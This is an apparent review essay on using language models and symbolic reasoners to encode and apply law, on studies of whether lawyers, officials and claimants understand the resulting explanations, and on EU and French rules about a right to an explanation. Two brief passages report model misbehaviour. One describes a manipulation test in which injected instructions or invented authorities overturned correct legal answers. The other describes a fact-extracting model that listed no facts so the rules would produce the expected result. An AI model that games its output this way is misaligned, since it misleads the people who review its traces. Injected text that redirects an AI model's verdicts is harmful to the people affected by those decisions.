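The second and third steps are exact, and anyone can repeat them. In the first step, the record links "serious" to a passage about the injury, so a defence lawyer could dispute it, but the record doesn't show why the injury counted as serious. If the model had recorded "minor", the solver would have produced an equally clear derivation of a much shorter sentence. The rules also don't explain the exact number of months, which the model chose from a range of seven years.

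The finished record can also omit how the system reached its facts. When the two sides' facts or proposed articles conflict, Z3 reports which statements are incompatible, and the system extracts the facts again or repairs the formal constraints. It repeats this until no conflicts remain or it has rejected every article. Unless somebody keeps the earlier versions, a reader will not learn that the system changed a fact or adjusted a rule while deciding the case.

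A model also helped to write LexGuard's rules. Chen and colleagues checked that the rules were well formed, looked for contradictions, and tested whether known cases triggered the expected clauses. One of their formulas still looks doubtful. Each aggravating factor raises the minimum sentence, each mitigating factor lowers the maximum, and the solver rejects the provision if the minimum exceeds the maximum. Suppose a clause sets a sentence of 0 to 36 months, and a defendant has one factor of each kind, both of 20 months. The minimum becomes 20 and the maximum 16, so the solver would reject the clause even though the defendant committed the offence it describes, whereas a court would weigh the two factors against each other.

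LexGuard was more accurate than GPT-5.2 alone, mostly by a small margin. Chen and colleagues measured how well each system named the articles that courts had applied, using the F1 score, which combines the share of named articles that were right with the share of right articles that were named. On a large set of Chinese judgments, LexGuard scored 79.0 for articles that define offences and GPT-5.2 scored 75.5. For general provisions, such as those on surrender or repeat offending, LexGuard scored 39.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 31.1. In a separate experiment on the same judgments, GPT-5.2 scored only 69.9 for offences, so the size of LexGuard's gain on offences is uncertain. LexGuard improved most clearly at telling apart similar offences, such as theft and fraud. When one of a group of similar articles applied, LexGuard chose exactly the right ones in 89% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 59%.

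The solver gave much less protection against manipulation. Chen and colleagues added material that should make no legal difference, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. About half of LexGuard's correct answers became wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5.2's. A solver can't help if the added text has changed the facts or articles that the model passes to it. These percentages rest on few cases, however. In the detailed results for the large set of judgments, LexGuard named exactly the right articles in only 15 of 145 test pairs before any attack.

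Tax law allows a cleaner version of this arrangement, because people can write the rules once and leave only the cases to the model. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses a dataset called SARA, for which people translated nine sections of US federal tax law, and a set of cases, into Prolog by hand. *DeonticBench* (2026) includes a program of this kind for a taxpayer called Alice. If she is a surviving spouse, the program charges 15% on taxable income up to $36,900, then 28% on income up to $89,150. For an income of $50,000 the calculation is:

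```
0.15 × 36,900             =  5,535
0.28 × (50,000 − 36,900)  =  3,668
tax                       =  9,203
```

Alice can check every figure in the calculation. But she counts as a surviving spouse only if, among other things, her spouse died recently enough and she keeps a home for a dependent child. In a system that starts from a written account of her situation, a model has to work out whether she meets these conditions. If it gets this wrong, the calculation will use the wrong tax rates, even though it applies them correctly.

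SARA's designers edited the nine sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, so good results on SARA would show that a model can classify clear facts under clear law. Disputed facts and vague terms would be a harder test. Evidence from other systems can also be narrow. *Reasoners or Translators* (2026) notes that one earlier solver-based method reported results only for amounts of tax, not for whether a statement about the law follows from a case.

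### A model applies the statute itself

A model can also read the law and the facts and answer directly. *Confidently Wrong* tested this in spring 2026 on rules with chained exceptions. Paul Simpson, John Kozak and Lisa Doake wrote the paper. All three work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine and therefore benefits if models do badly. They published their scenarios, prompts and results, and withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

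One of their test laws is an invented statute on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, but anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. As a formula:

```
ready  =  (hours ≥ 500 and licence)
          or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital)
          or hours ≥ 1000
```

For a 59-year-old applicant with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence, the first line fails because of the missing licence and the second because of age. The third line holds, so the applicant is ready to fly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. The Claude models seem to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

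Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right and wrongly rejected the applicant in the other seven. It gave the wrong answer to those seven in all ten further runs of each, so a majority vote would not have helped. When prompted to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but approved 20 who did not qualify.

Most of these errors soon disappeared. By April 2026 Opus 4.6, tested under the same model name and with the same prompt, got 67 of the 68 right, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them. On a set of harder insurance scenarios written to make models fail, Opus 4.7 scored 18 out of 20 and GPT-5.4 scored 19, or 20 when it reasoned before answering. Models released since then will probably do better, so errors on clear rules are becoming a weaker argument for rule engines.

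The engine's perfect score on these scenarios is weak evidence that it interprets the law correctly, because its formal rules determined the right answers. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal tasks that Aethis did not write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, and the engine applied rules that a model had drafted from the task descriptions. The combination was right in 94.8% of cases, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 alone.

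The gain was largest for rules with several conditions. In deciding whether evidence is hearsay, for example, Sonnet 4.6 scored 77% alone and 90% with the engine. On the six tasks the researchers chose at random, most of which involve a single condition, the engine's lead over either Claude model was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 scored only 63% overall, but the worked examples in the prompt caused much of the shortfall. On one task, its score rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed them.

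The models' explanations are a bigger weakness than their accuracy. In the eligibility tests, the prompt asked for a verdict followed by the reasoning, so a model that hasn't deliberated first writes its reasons after it has committed to an answer. On the 20 hard insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 at its default setting did no extended reasoning beforehand, so its explanations were post hoc.

Every statement in an explanation of this kind can be true. A letter to the 59-year-old might correctly state that the applicant has no licence and is under 60, and quote both provisions, but leave out the provision on 1,000 hours. The applicant would have to know about that provision to find the mistake. The formula would show it in the third line.

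Defenders of direct application reasonably reply that a judge's written reasons do not record what happened in the judge's brain either, and that people assess them by whether they justify the result. A model's reasons can be assessed in the same way, and if they cite the right provisions and deal with the exceptions, the decision may be fully justified. This works for a single decision that someone reads carefully, but it is less helpful to an authority that makes thousands, because there is no set of rules that anyone can inspect to know how the model will treat the next applicant.

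### Exact inference and movable errors

The table compares what a reader can recover from the record in each arrangement. LexGuard belongs in both of the first two rows.

| Arrangement | Coding step | Classification step | Inference step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes the rules | The rules are readable, but the model's reasons for them are not | Depends on who enters the facts | Exact and repeatable |
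| A model classifies the facts for a solver | The rules are readable | The facts are listed, sometimes with the passage behind them, but not why they fit the legal terms | Exact and repeatable |
| A model applies the statute itself | No rules to inspect | Described in prose, if at all | Described in prose that may not match how the answer arose |

Combining a model with a reasoner has benefits beyond accuracy. A reasoner always gives the same answer for the same rules and facts, whereas Opus 4.6 changed its answers within weeks under the same name. Each conclusion can also be traced to a rule, and the rule to a provision. If the SteelForm rule is wrong, a lawyer can correct it once for all later cases, whereas a model's weights contain no separate rule to edit.

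The objection to this arrangement is that the remaining errors are concentrated in the coding and classification steps, and the trace makes them look as authoritative as everything else in it. Simpson and his colleagues accept this about their own engine, which guarantees that it executes its rules correctly but not that the rules are right. In their view, the arrangement moves uncertainty to a place where people can examine it. That is true only if people do examine it and can see what is wrong.

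People who check a model's translation of a rule into code don't always notice its mistakes. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four statements that a January 2024 model translated into code. The researchers accepted three wrong translations as correct and found the mistakes only while preparing the paper. One rule, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the ground, so two objects 400 kilometres apart in height counted as zero metres apart. The code ran without errors, and a reader could easily have assumed that "distance" included height. Newer models would probably avoid that mistake.

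Some of the nine models that encoded the same European provisions made the same mistake, so using more models does not remove the need for an outside check, such as the company reports that Bae used.

Pressure towards a particular answer can also come from inside the system. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model extracting facts sometimes listed none, so that the rules would yield the "false" that the scenario called for. The resulting trace would show a reasoner correctly failing to prove a conclusion. A reader would need to compare the list of facts with the original story to notice that the list should not have been empty.

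People can do part of this work before a model starts. Graus found that giving GPT-5.1 the questions and possible results made the structure of its encodings 37% to 54% more similar to the official ones. Graus suggests that legal experts should specify the questions and results, let a model draft the logic, and then check the draft. An expert who had to list the inputs for SteelForm would have had to consider which organisation was processing the data, and for what purpose.

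## Do the people who receive these explanations understand them?

Graus's proposal that experts check a model's draft rules works only if the experts can read the draft and notice its errors. A lawyer who reviews an encoding compares its rules with the statute. An official who uses the encoding decides whether to accept its answer in a particular case. The person affected has to work out whether to accept the decision, supply a missing fact or appeal. Researchers have run small tests with lawyers and with people in the role of officials, but they seem to have done little testing of whether affected people understand explanations from encoded rules.

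### Law students reading Catala

Catala's designers learned from interviews at a French administration that its lawyers write specifications in ordinary language and programmers turn them into code, often without going back to the statute. The specifications are often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. Under Catala, the two groups would work together on a file that contains both the law and the code. The designers expect lawyers to observe and review the code, not write it. *Catala* describes a small test of whether lawyers can read the code.

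Eighteen students from a master's programme in intellectual property and digital law at Panthéon-Sorbonne University joined a two-hour video conference. They came from a course taught by a lawyer friend of the project, and none had programmed before. They first heard a 30-minute presentation that contained no code. The designers then took 15 minutes to explain the first paragraph of section 121, the US tax rule on home sales, and gave the students the matching code. After ten minutes of reading, the students answered five questions:

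1. Did they understand the project, or was something unclear?
2. Could they read the code "without getting a headache"?
3. Could they understand the code?
4. Could they connect it to the meaning of the law?
5. Could they certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more, and if not, did it contain mistakes?

The students next spent 15 minutes questioning the designers as a group, then answered the same five questions again. The designers sorted the written answers into positive, negative and mixed. Positive answers increased considerably in the second round, and the designers concluded that lawyers can grasp the gist of Catala quickly. However, the first four questions were only about how well the students thought they understood. The students had also just talked with the people who made the language and would read their answers.

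The fifth question is more informative, because the designers had planted a bug by replacing a ≤ sign with ≥. In the second round, seven students certified the code. Two of them spotted the bug and presumably meant that the code was otherwise right. The designers found this very encouraging after such a short course, but the other five had vouched for code with a reversed comparison. In a rule that requires at least two years of residence, a reversed sign would exclude the people who had lived there longest.

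Seven people are too few to estimate how often lawyers would notice such a bug, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The designers do not report whether any of the other students found it, and they concede that the results lack "the rigor of a scientific user study". They think so many students refused to certify because they were unfamiliar with American tax law and because the word "certify" suggests readiness to defend the answer in court. That may be right, but refusing was also the correct answer, since the code was wrong. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether lawyers find more mistakes in Catala than in a specification written in French.

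*Eiger* (2022) reports comments from people who worked through BEPS rules, which aim to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. Their remarks about clients suggest they were tax advisers. One found the code helpful for calculations but said it left out the regulation's explanatory text, which an adviser would still have to give the client in another form. Another felt comfortable after the second session and said the work had not required in-depth knowledge of the underlying material. A reviewer without that knowledge can check a formula but is unlikely to notice that it is based on a misreading of the regulation.

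Researchers could easily test some claims about readability, such as Satoh's view that lawyers find negated conditions hard to follow. They could give two groups of lawyers the same provision, written with negated conditions for one group and implicit exceptions for the other, and ask them to decide ten cases. The Logical English paper in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues cites Satoh's argument but no such comparison.

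### Officials with unreliable advice

An official usually sees the program's answer to one case, not the whole encoding. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visible rules help people notice when the answer is wrong. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence permits under Dutch immigration rules and could only grant or refuse each one. In one condition they had no advice. In another, a machine-learning model suggested a decision and gave its level of certainty. In the third, a rule-based program suggested a decision and let them look at its rules and input data. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong in both advice conditions, for example by feeding in false data or using rules that did not suit the context.

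| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Advice that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so participants could not have gained by simply following it. Yet they made 4.2 mistakes on average when they could see the rules, compared with 6.8 without advice. The rules and data probably drew their attention to the conditions that mattered. The model's certainty figures may also have helped by showing which suggestions to doubt.

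The advantage of visible rules over machine learning is smaller, at 1.15 cases out of 30. Based on the published variances, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.2. Nobody received the rule-based advice with the rules hidden, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing them. Most participants were master's students, and "experienced" meant having applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit, not having decided such applications. Janssen and colleagues also left out contested cases, in which an official would most need to question the rules. Even the experienced participants missed some of the wrong suggestions.

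According to Svensson (2002), several studies found that Tessec, an expert system developed in the 1980s, could improve decisions on social assistance in the Netherlands, although municipalities did not adopt it. But an explanation helps only if the official reads it. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, found that 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system every time it was wrong. These 36 reported less mental effort, remembered less, and thought the cases were easier than the others did. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

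Displaying rules may even encourage this. In an experiment with 84 people, *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998) found that participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. If officials today react the same way, a proof trace could make them check less. Both studies are more than 25 years old, and people who have since seen chatbots make mistakes may be more sceptical.

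### Rewriting a proof in plain language

Few claimants could read a Prolog trace, so some researchers have a language model rewrite it. In *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the output of CrossJustice, a rule-based system that tells suspects in the European Union which rights they have in criminal proceedings. In their example, a suspect in the Netherlands doesn't speak Dutch, and the authorities have classed a document in the case as essential. Under an EU directive, he has a right to a translation at the state's expense, which may be oral if this does not make the proceedings unfair. The program's trace lists these rights and the conditions he meets.

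In its first attempts, GPT-4o often overlooked the oral option and told the reader that the translation would be written. It also replaced "essential" with broader or narrower terms and missed how one rule depended on another. Billi and colleagues then gave it the directive and the Dutch code of criminal procedure, divided into separate articles. They also told it to use every term in the trace and to write under fixed headings for a summary, the person's rights, and why the person has them. The final text included all the relevant facts and represented the program's inferences correctly.

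Legal and IT experts made that judgement by considering whether the text preserved the meaning of the program's output, whether its structure and wording suited lay readers, and whether it left anything out. They gave no scores, and no lay reader took part. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o can restate this trace accurately after careful prompting. Its only evidence that a suspect would understand the result is the opinion of experts who already understood it.

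The final text also went beyond the proof by telling the suspect that he could complain about the quality of the translation, a right that the directive grants but the program's rules omit. Billi and colleagues count this as a success, because the model found relevant law and applied it. The addition is correct and useful, but the reasoner never derived it, and a lay reader could not tell it apart from the proved statements. When the model explained the suspect's rights under Dutch law, it did not mention a similar right, although Dutch law contains one. A reader comparing the two explanations could wrongly conclude that Dutch law gives no such right.

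In a second test, on a loan contract written as a program, GPT-4o made an early mistake that sounded reasonable and would have been hard for a lay reader to detect. After a 48-hour grace period, the program checks which stage the contract has reached. GPT-4o instead wrote that it checks whether the borrower still owes money. Better prompts corrected the mistake, but the model still occasionally gave legal significance to purely technical steps.

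Small changes in wording can also change what an explanation means. Suppose a trace for the driver at the traffic lights contains the line "there is no evidence that a sign permits the turn", and a model shortens it to "there was no sign". The new sentence is easier to read, but it presents a lack of evidence as a finding of fact.

Software could catch some of these departures by matching each sentence of the letter to a line of the trace and flagging any sentence or line left unmatched. It would have flagged the added right to complain, and an official could have confirmed it and labelled its source. It would probably have missed the altered meaning of "essential". Fixed templates, like those Huynh's team used, avoid the problem because people choose the wording in advance, but somebody has to write a template for every kind of statement.

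### Fragments from a human rights classifier

Post hoc explanations of an opaque model can fail even with expert readers. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that is enough to preserve the prediction and whose removal changes it. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

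The researchers chose ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case, knowing that the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

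Many of the passages were unreadable fragments, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28", whereas the first expert had selected whole paragraphs or long parts of them. MaRC's fragments still reflected what drove the model, so an explanation can be faithful to a model but useless to a lawyer. On a scale of how well the passages alone reproduce the model's confidence, MaRC scored 0.61 and random selection scored 0.25.

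Only one expert judged the passages, and the methods' settings were partly responsible for the fragments. ISR, for instance, could select as few as five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A method that had to choose whole paragraphs would have produced more readable results. The researchers tried to replace the second expert with language models. The best of the three, Llama 3.1, reached only fair agreement on whether passages were sufficient, with a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With so few cases, the true figure could be from 0.05 to 0.71.

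An encoding would not produce fragments like these, because a coder writes its conditions as complete statements. But nobody has given proof traces to the same kind of expert under the same conditions, and current language models can write reasons in full sentences. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated models' reasoning on 22 human rights cases step by step, with the court's own assessment beside them. Researchers could rate proof traces the same way, though this would measure the quality of the reasons, not whether a claimant understands them.

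### What affected people have told researchers

In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), applicants for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, described struggling with the language of decision letters, being unable to check how the agency had calculated their benefits, and not understanding that they could challenge the amount. Encoded rules are supposed to solve this problem, and a trace of how they were applied would at least contain the calculation.

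Members of the public interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) expected explanations to help them find errors, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, and prepare appeals. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." These expectations are reasonable, but they are not evidence that explanations work.

*Information That Matters* (2024) comes closer to a test. Twelve participants asked questions about algorithmic decisions, received explanations, and rated their own understanding before and after. The ratings rose for two participants, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. A lower rating can be a good sign if the explanation showed someone that the system was more complicated than they had thought, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the explanations worked. A test would have to ask participants questions with right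 answers.

Experiments with invented decisions have another weakness. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) acknowledges that the scenarios in its own studies did not affect the participants, who could neither ask for a human review nor appeal.

### The missing experiment

No controlled study seems to have measured whether explanations of rule-based public decisions help people understand the decision, detect an error or win an appeal. Such a study could use an encoded benefits law and a set of decisions, some correct and some with planted errors, such as an income the agency entered wrongly, a lodger it recorded as a partner, or an exception the coders left out. Researchers would randomly give claimants the bare decision, the decision with a trace, a plain-language version of the trace, or a letter from a caseworker. They would then ask the claimants why the agency reached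 the result, what fact would change it, and whether to appeal.

A test of these explanations needs to include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because a letter that made everyone suspicious would also lead people to detect more errors. The best measure compares the share of wrong decisions that people challenge with the share of correct decisions they challenge. If a trace raised the detection of errors from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of showing the difference.

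Traces would probably help most with errors of fact, since claimants know their own income and who lives with them. Traces would help less with an omitted exception, like the one missing from OpenFisca, because a trace can't include a rule that the encoding lacks. If the experiment confirmed this, an agency would have a reason to send a list of the statute's exceptions with the trace.

Researchers can measure success in appeals only with real decisions. An agency could add a trace to a random selection of its usual letters and track the appeals that follow. A fall in appeals would not be enough to show success. A clear explanation may help somebody see that they have no reason to appeal, as one participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* pointed out. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of explanations that justify a decision after the fact to discourage appeals,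 and notes that letters written by officials carry the same risk. The agency would therefore need to count successful appeals and have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

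## What explanation does the law require, and do encoded rules supply it?

In European Union law, the main purpose of an explanation is to let its recipient contest the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when a program of any kind has decided their case alone. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, adds a right that depends on whether the program counts as an AI system, which is hard to settle for encoded rules.

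An invented case helps in comparing these duties. Ana applies for a housing benefit that goes to people with a household income of no more than €1,500 a month, and a partner's income counts. She has €1,200 a month, including rent from her lodger Luis, who earns €900. A data-matching program finds both names at one address and records Luis as her partner. The encoded rules then refuse the benefit, with this trace:

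```
Ana's income                                1,200
Luis is Ana's partner                       (fact)
a partner's income counts                   + 900
household income                            2,100
2,100 > 1,500, so Ana is not entitled
```

### Decisions without a human

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR apply when an organisation obtains personal data, either from the person or another source. If it will use the data for automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for the same information later, including after a decision.

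Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, people can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it would for Ana's benefit, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

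These articles don't mention AI. A short program that refuses Ana's claim without human involvement is subject to Article 22, just as a neural network would be. A website where people only check whether they might need a permit isn't covered, because it makes no decision about them.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had produced it.

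The Court treated the score itself as the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, even though, as the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* points out, a bank employee had made the final refusal. A benefits office that buys eligibility results from a software company and routinely signs them off is in a similar position to the bank. The ruling concerned a statistical score, though, so extending it to a yes-or-no result from encoded rules is an argument by analogy.

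Human involvement earlier in the process also matters. Suppose Luis had been recorded as Ana's partner because an official decided so after an interview, not because of a data match. The rest of the calculation would still be automatic, but the authority could argue that the decision no longer rested solely on automated processing. Ana's right to an explanation would then be weakest in a case that depended on a person's judgement. She could still ask for the data held about her under Article 15, and could find that they list Luis as her partner.

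### Why a bare formula is not enough

The Court explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, but the phone company had received the opposite result.

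An Austrian court asked an expert what a company had to disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert's list included the data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

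The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the processing does not excuse a failure to explain it. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

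This ruling counts against Cristani and colleagues' idea that an encoding is itself an explanation. A file of rules in Defeasible Deontic Logic is an algorithm, and a full proof trace describes every step. Giving a claimant either one would probably not be enough, however faithful it was. Ana's five lines might be enough because they are short and need little translation, but a trace from a whole benefits act would not.

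Encodings do well on the words "actually applied" because the trace records the procedure that produced the answer, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its verdict. Dun & Bradstreet's account seemed to disagree with the real result, a problem that a reasoner avoids by printing its own derivation.

An encoding also makes it easy to work out what would have changed the result, but somebody has to choose which change to report. Both of these statements about Ana are true:

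- If her household income had been €600 lower, she would have received the benefit.
- If the authority had not recorded Luis as her partner, her household income would have been €1,200 and she would have received the benefit.

The first statement would lead Ana to think she earns too much, while the second shows her the mistake. A program could test each recorded fact and list those that would reverse the outcome if changed alone. For most benefit claims, the list would be short. The Court left national courts to decide what is sufficient in a given case, so a national court might still find that an authority complied by sending only the first statement.

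A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply refuse to provide one. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A public encoding of a public statute should rarely raise this problem, although a private vendor's encoding might.

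### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Four conditions apply:

- The decision rests on the output of a high-risk AI system.
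- The system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act, other than under the heading of critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so Ana's claim falls in a listed area. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore adds most for people whose cases an official decided with a system's help.

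Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give recruitment examples that suggest which systems might qualify. A tool that confirms whether an applicant is on a professional register is exempt, but one that compiles background checks into a risk category is not. By analogy, software that only confirmed Ana's address might be exempt, but software that concluded she and Luis were a couple probably would not be.

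Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the Act, and that date has not changed. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and the new text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe also notes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

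The right has therefore applied since August, but it may not yet cover any systems, because the postponed provisions include Article 6 (Chapter III, Section 1), which determines which systems are high-risk. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include organisations that use a system, and the exemption covers the whole regulation except its prohibitions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the exemption in similarly broad terms. Read literally, Article 111(2) leaves Ana unable to use Article 86 against any benefits system running today. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030.

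A court might adopt a more generous reading, reasoning that Annex III identifies the uses clearly enough and that Parliament and the Council chose not to postpone Article 86. Until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Is an encoding an AI system?

Software that is not an AI system can't be a high-risk one. Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system must, among other things, infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory explanation, names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge" as techniques that make this possible. But the same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An encoded statute fits both the logic-based description and the exclusion, since a reasoner infers conclusions from its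 rules and people wrote all of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to help with such cases. They are not binding, and the Commission writes that whether a system meets the definition cannot be determined automatically. For three kinds of legal software, taken in order, they give increasingly firm grounds for counting the software as an AI system.

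Suppose a programmer writes a calculator for Ana's benefit that follows a fixed sequence, adding the incomes, comparing the sum with €1,500 and printing the result. The Commission excludes software from the definition of an AI system if it follows fixed human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, as ordinary spreadsheets and database filters do. The calculator is therefore also excluded, even though its result determines whether Ana can pay her rent.

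A defeasible reasoner such as Houdini receives rules in any order, works out which apply and resolves conflicts between them. The Commission lists inference engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems among the logic-based techniques, and describes such systems as applying predefined rules to new situations. This points towards including defeasible reasoners. A defender of the exclusion would reply that the reasoner has no freedom, because it always returns the same answer for the same rules and facts.

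The U-turn rules show that the distinction may have little to do with the decision. They involve two possible facts, a traffic light and a sign, and each is either on record or not, so there are four cases. If someone ran the reasoner on all four and stored the answers in a table, a program that only looked up the table would give drivers the same answers. That program looks like basic data processing, but the Commission also counts the building of a system as part of its life, and excludes only software that involved no reasoning at any stage. A table generated by a reasoner might therefore count as AI, while an identical table typed by an official would not.

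If a neuro-symbolic system uses a language model to read Ana's file and decide that Luis is her partner, the definition almost certainly covers it, because the system uses machine learning even if exact rules do the rest. The case is harder if a model only drafted the rules, lawyers approved them, and a conventional program now runs them. No model is involved in daily use, but the rules were not defined "solely" by people, and building the system involved machine learning. An authority could argue that its lawyers made the rules their own by adopting them. That argument would be stronger if they had checked each rule than if they had approved a batch.

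The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) said their examples lacked an obvious underlying logic, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticized them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The final version, from July 2025, partly supports these criticisms. It names early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which would include MYCIN, as prominent examples of AI, but elsewhere mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, without explaining how to tell the two apart.

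The 2026 amendment makes it harder to argue that rule-based software is always outside the Act, because a new annex on the bodies that assess AI systems includes a code for systems based on "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". The code confirms that some such systems are AI, but it does not specify which ones.

If a simple calculator produces Ana's refusal and an official signs it after real consideration, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because a human made the decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply because the calculator is not AI. She would have to rely on national law.

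### France's duty to explain

French law attaches its duties to algorithmic processing in general, so the authorities don't have to ask whether a program is AI. Under article L. 311-3-1 of the code that governs relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision that rests on such processing must mention the fact. On request, the authority must explain the main features of how it used the processing. An implementing decree lists four items that it has to supply in intelligible form:

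- how much, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision;
- the data it used and where they came from;
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations that the processing carried out.

In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law, arguing that the administration would be giving up its power to machines whose rules might change by themselves. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the provision in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It reasoned that the law lets an authority apply criteria it has defined in advance, but does not let it decide without a legal basis or apply rules other than the law in force.

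It also relied on the safeguards around the provision. If an authority can't communicate how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. A claimant can ask the administration to reconsider, and it may not answer that appeal by algorithm alone. The program may not process sensitive data, such as health data. The authority must control the processing well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. This excludes algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

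Encoded rules fit these conditions unusually well because people set them in advance and can read them. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that omits the required notice has been void, so authorities have a strong reason to build the notice into their software.

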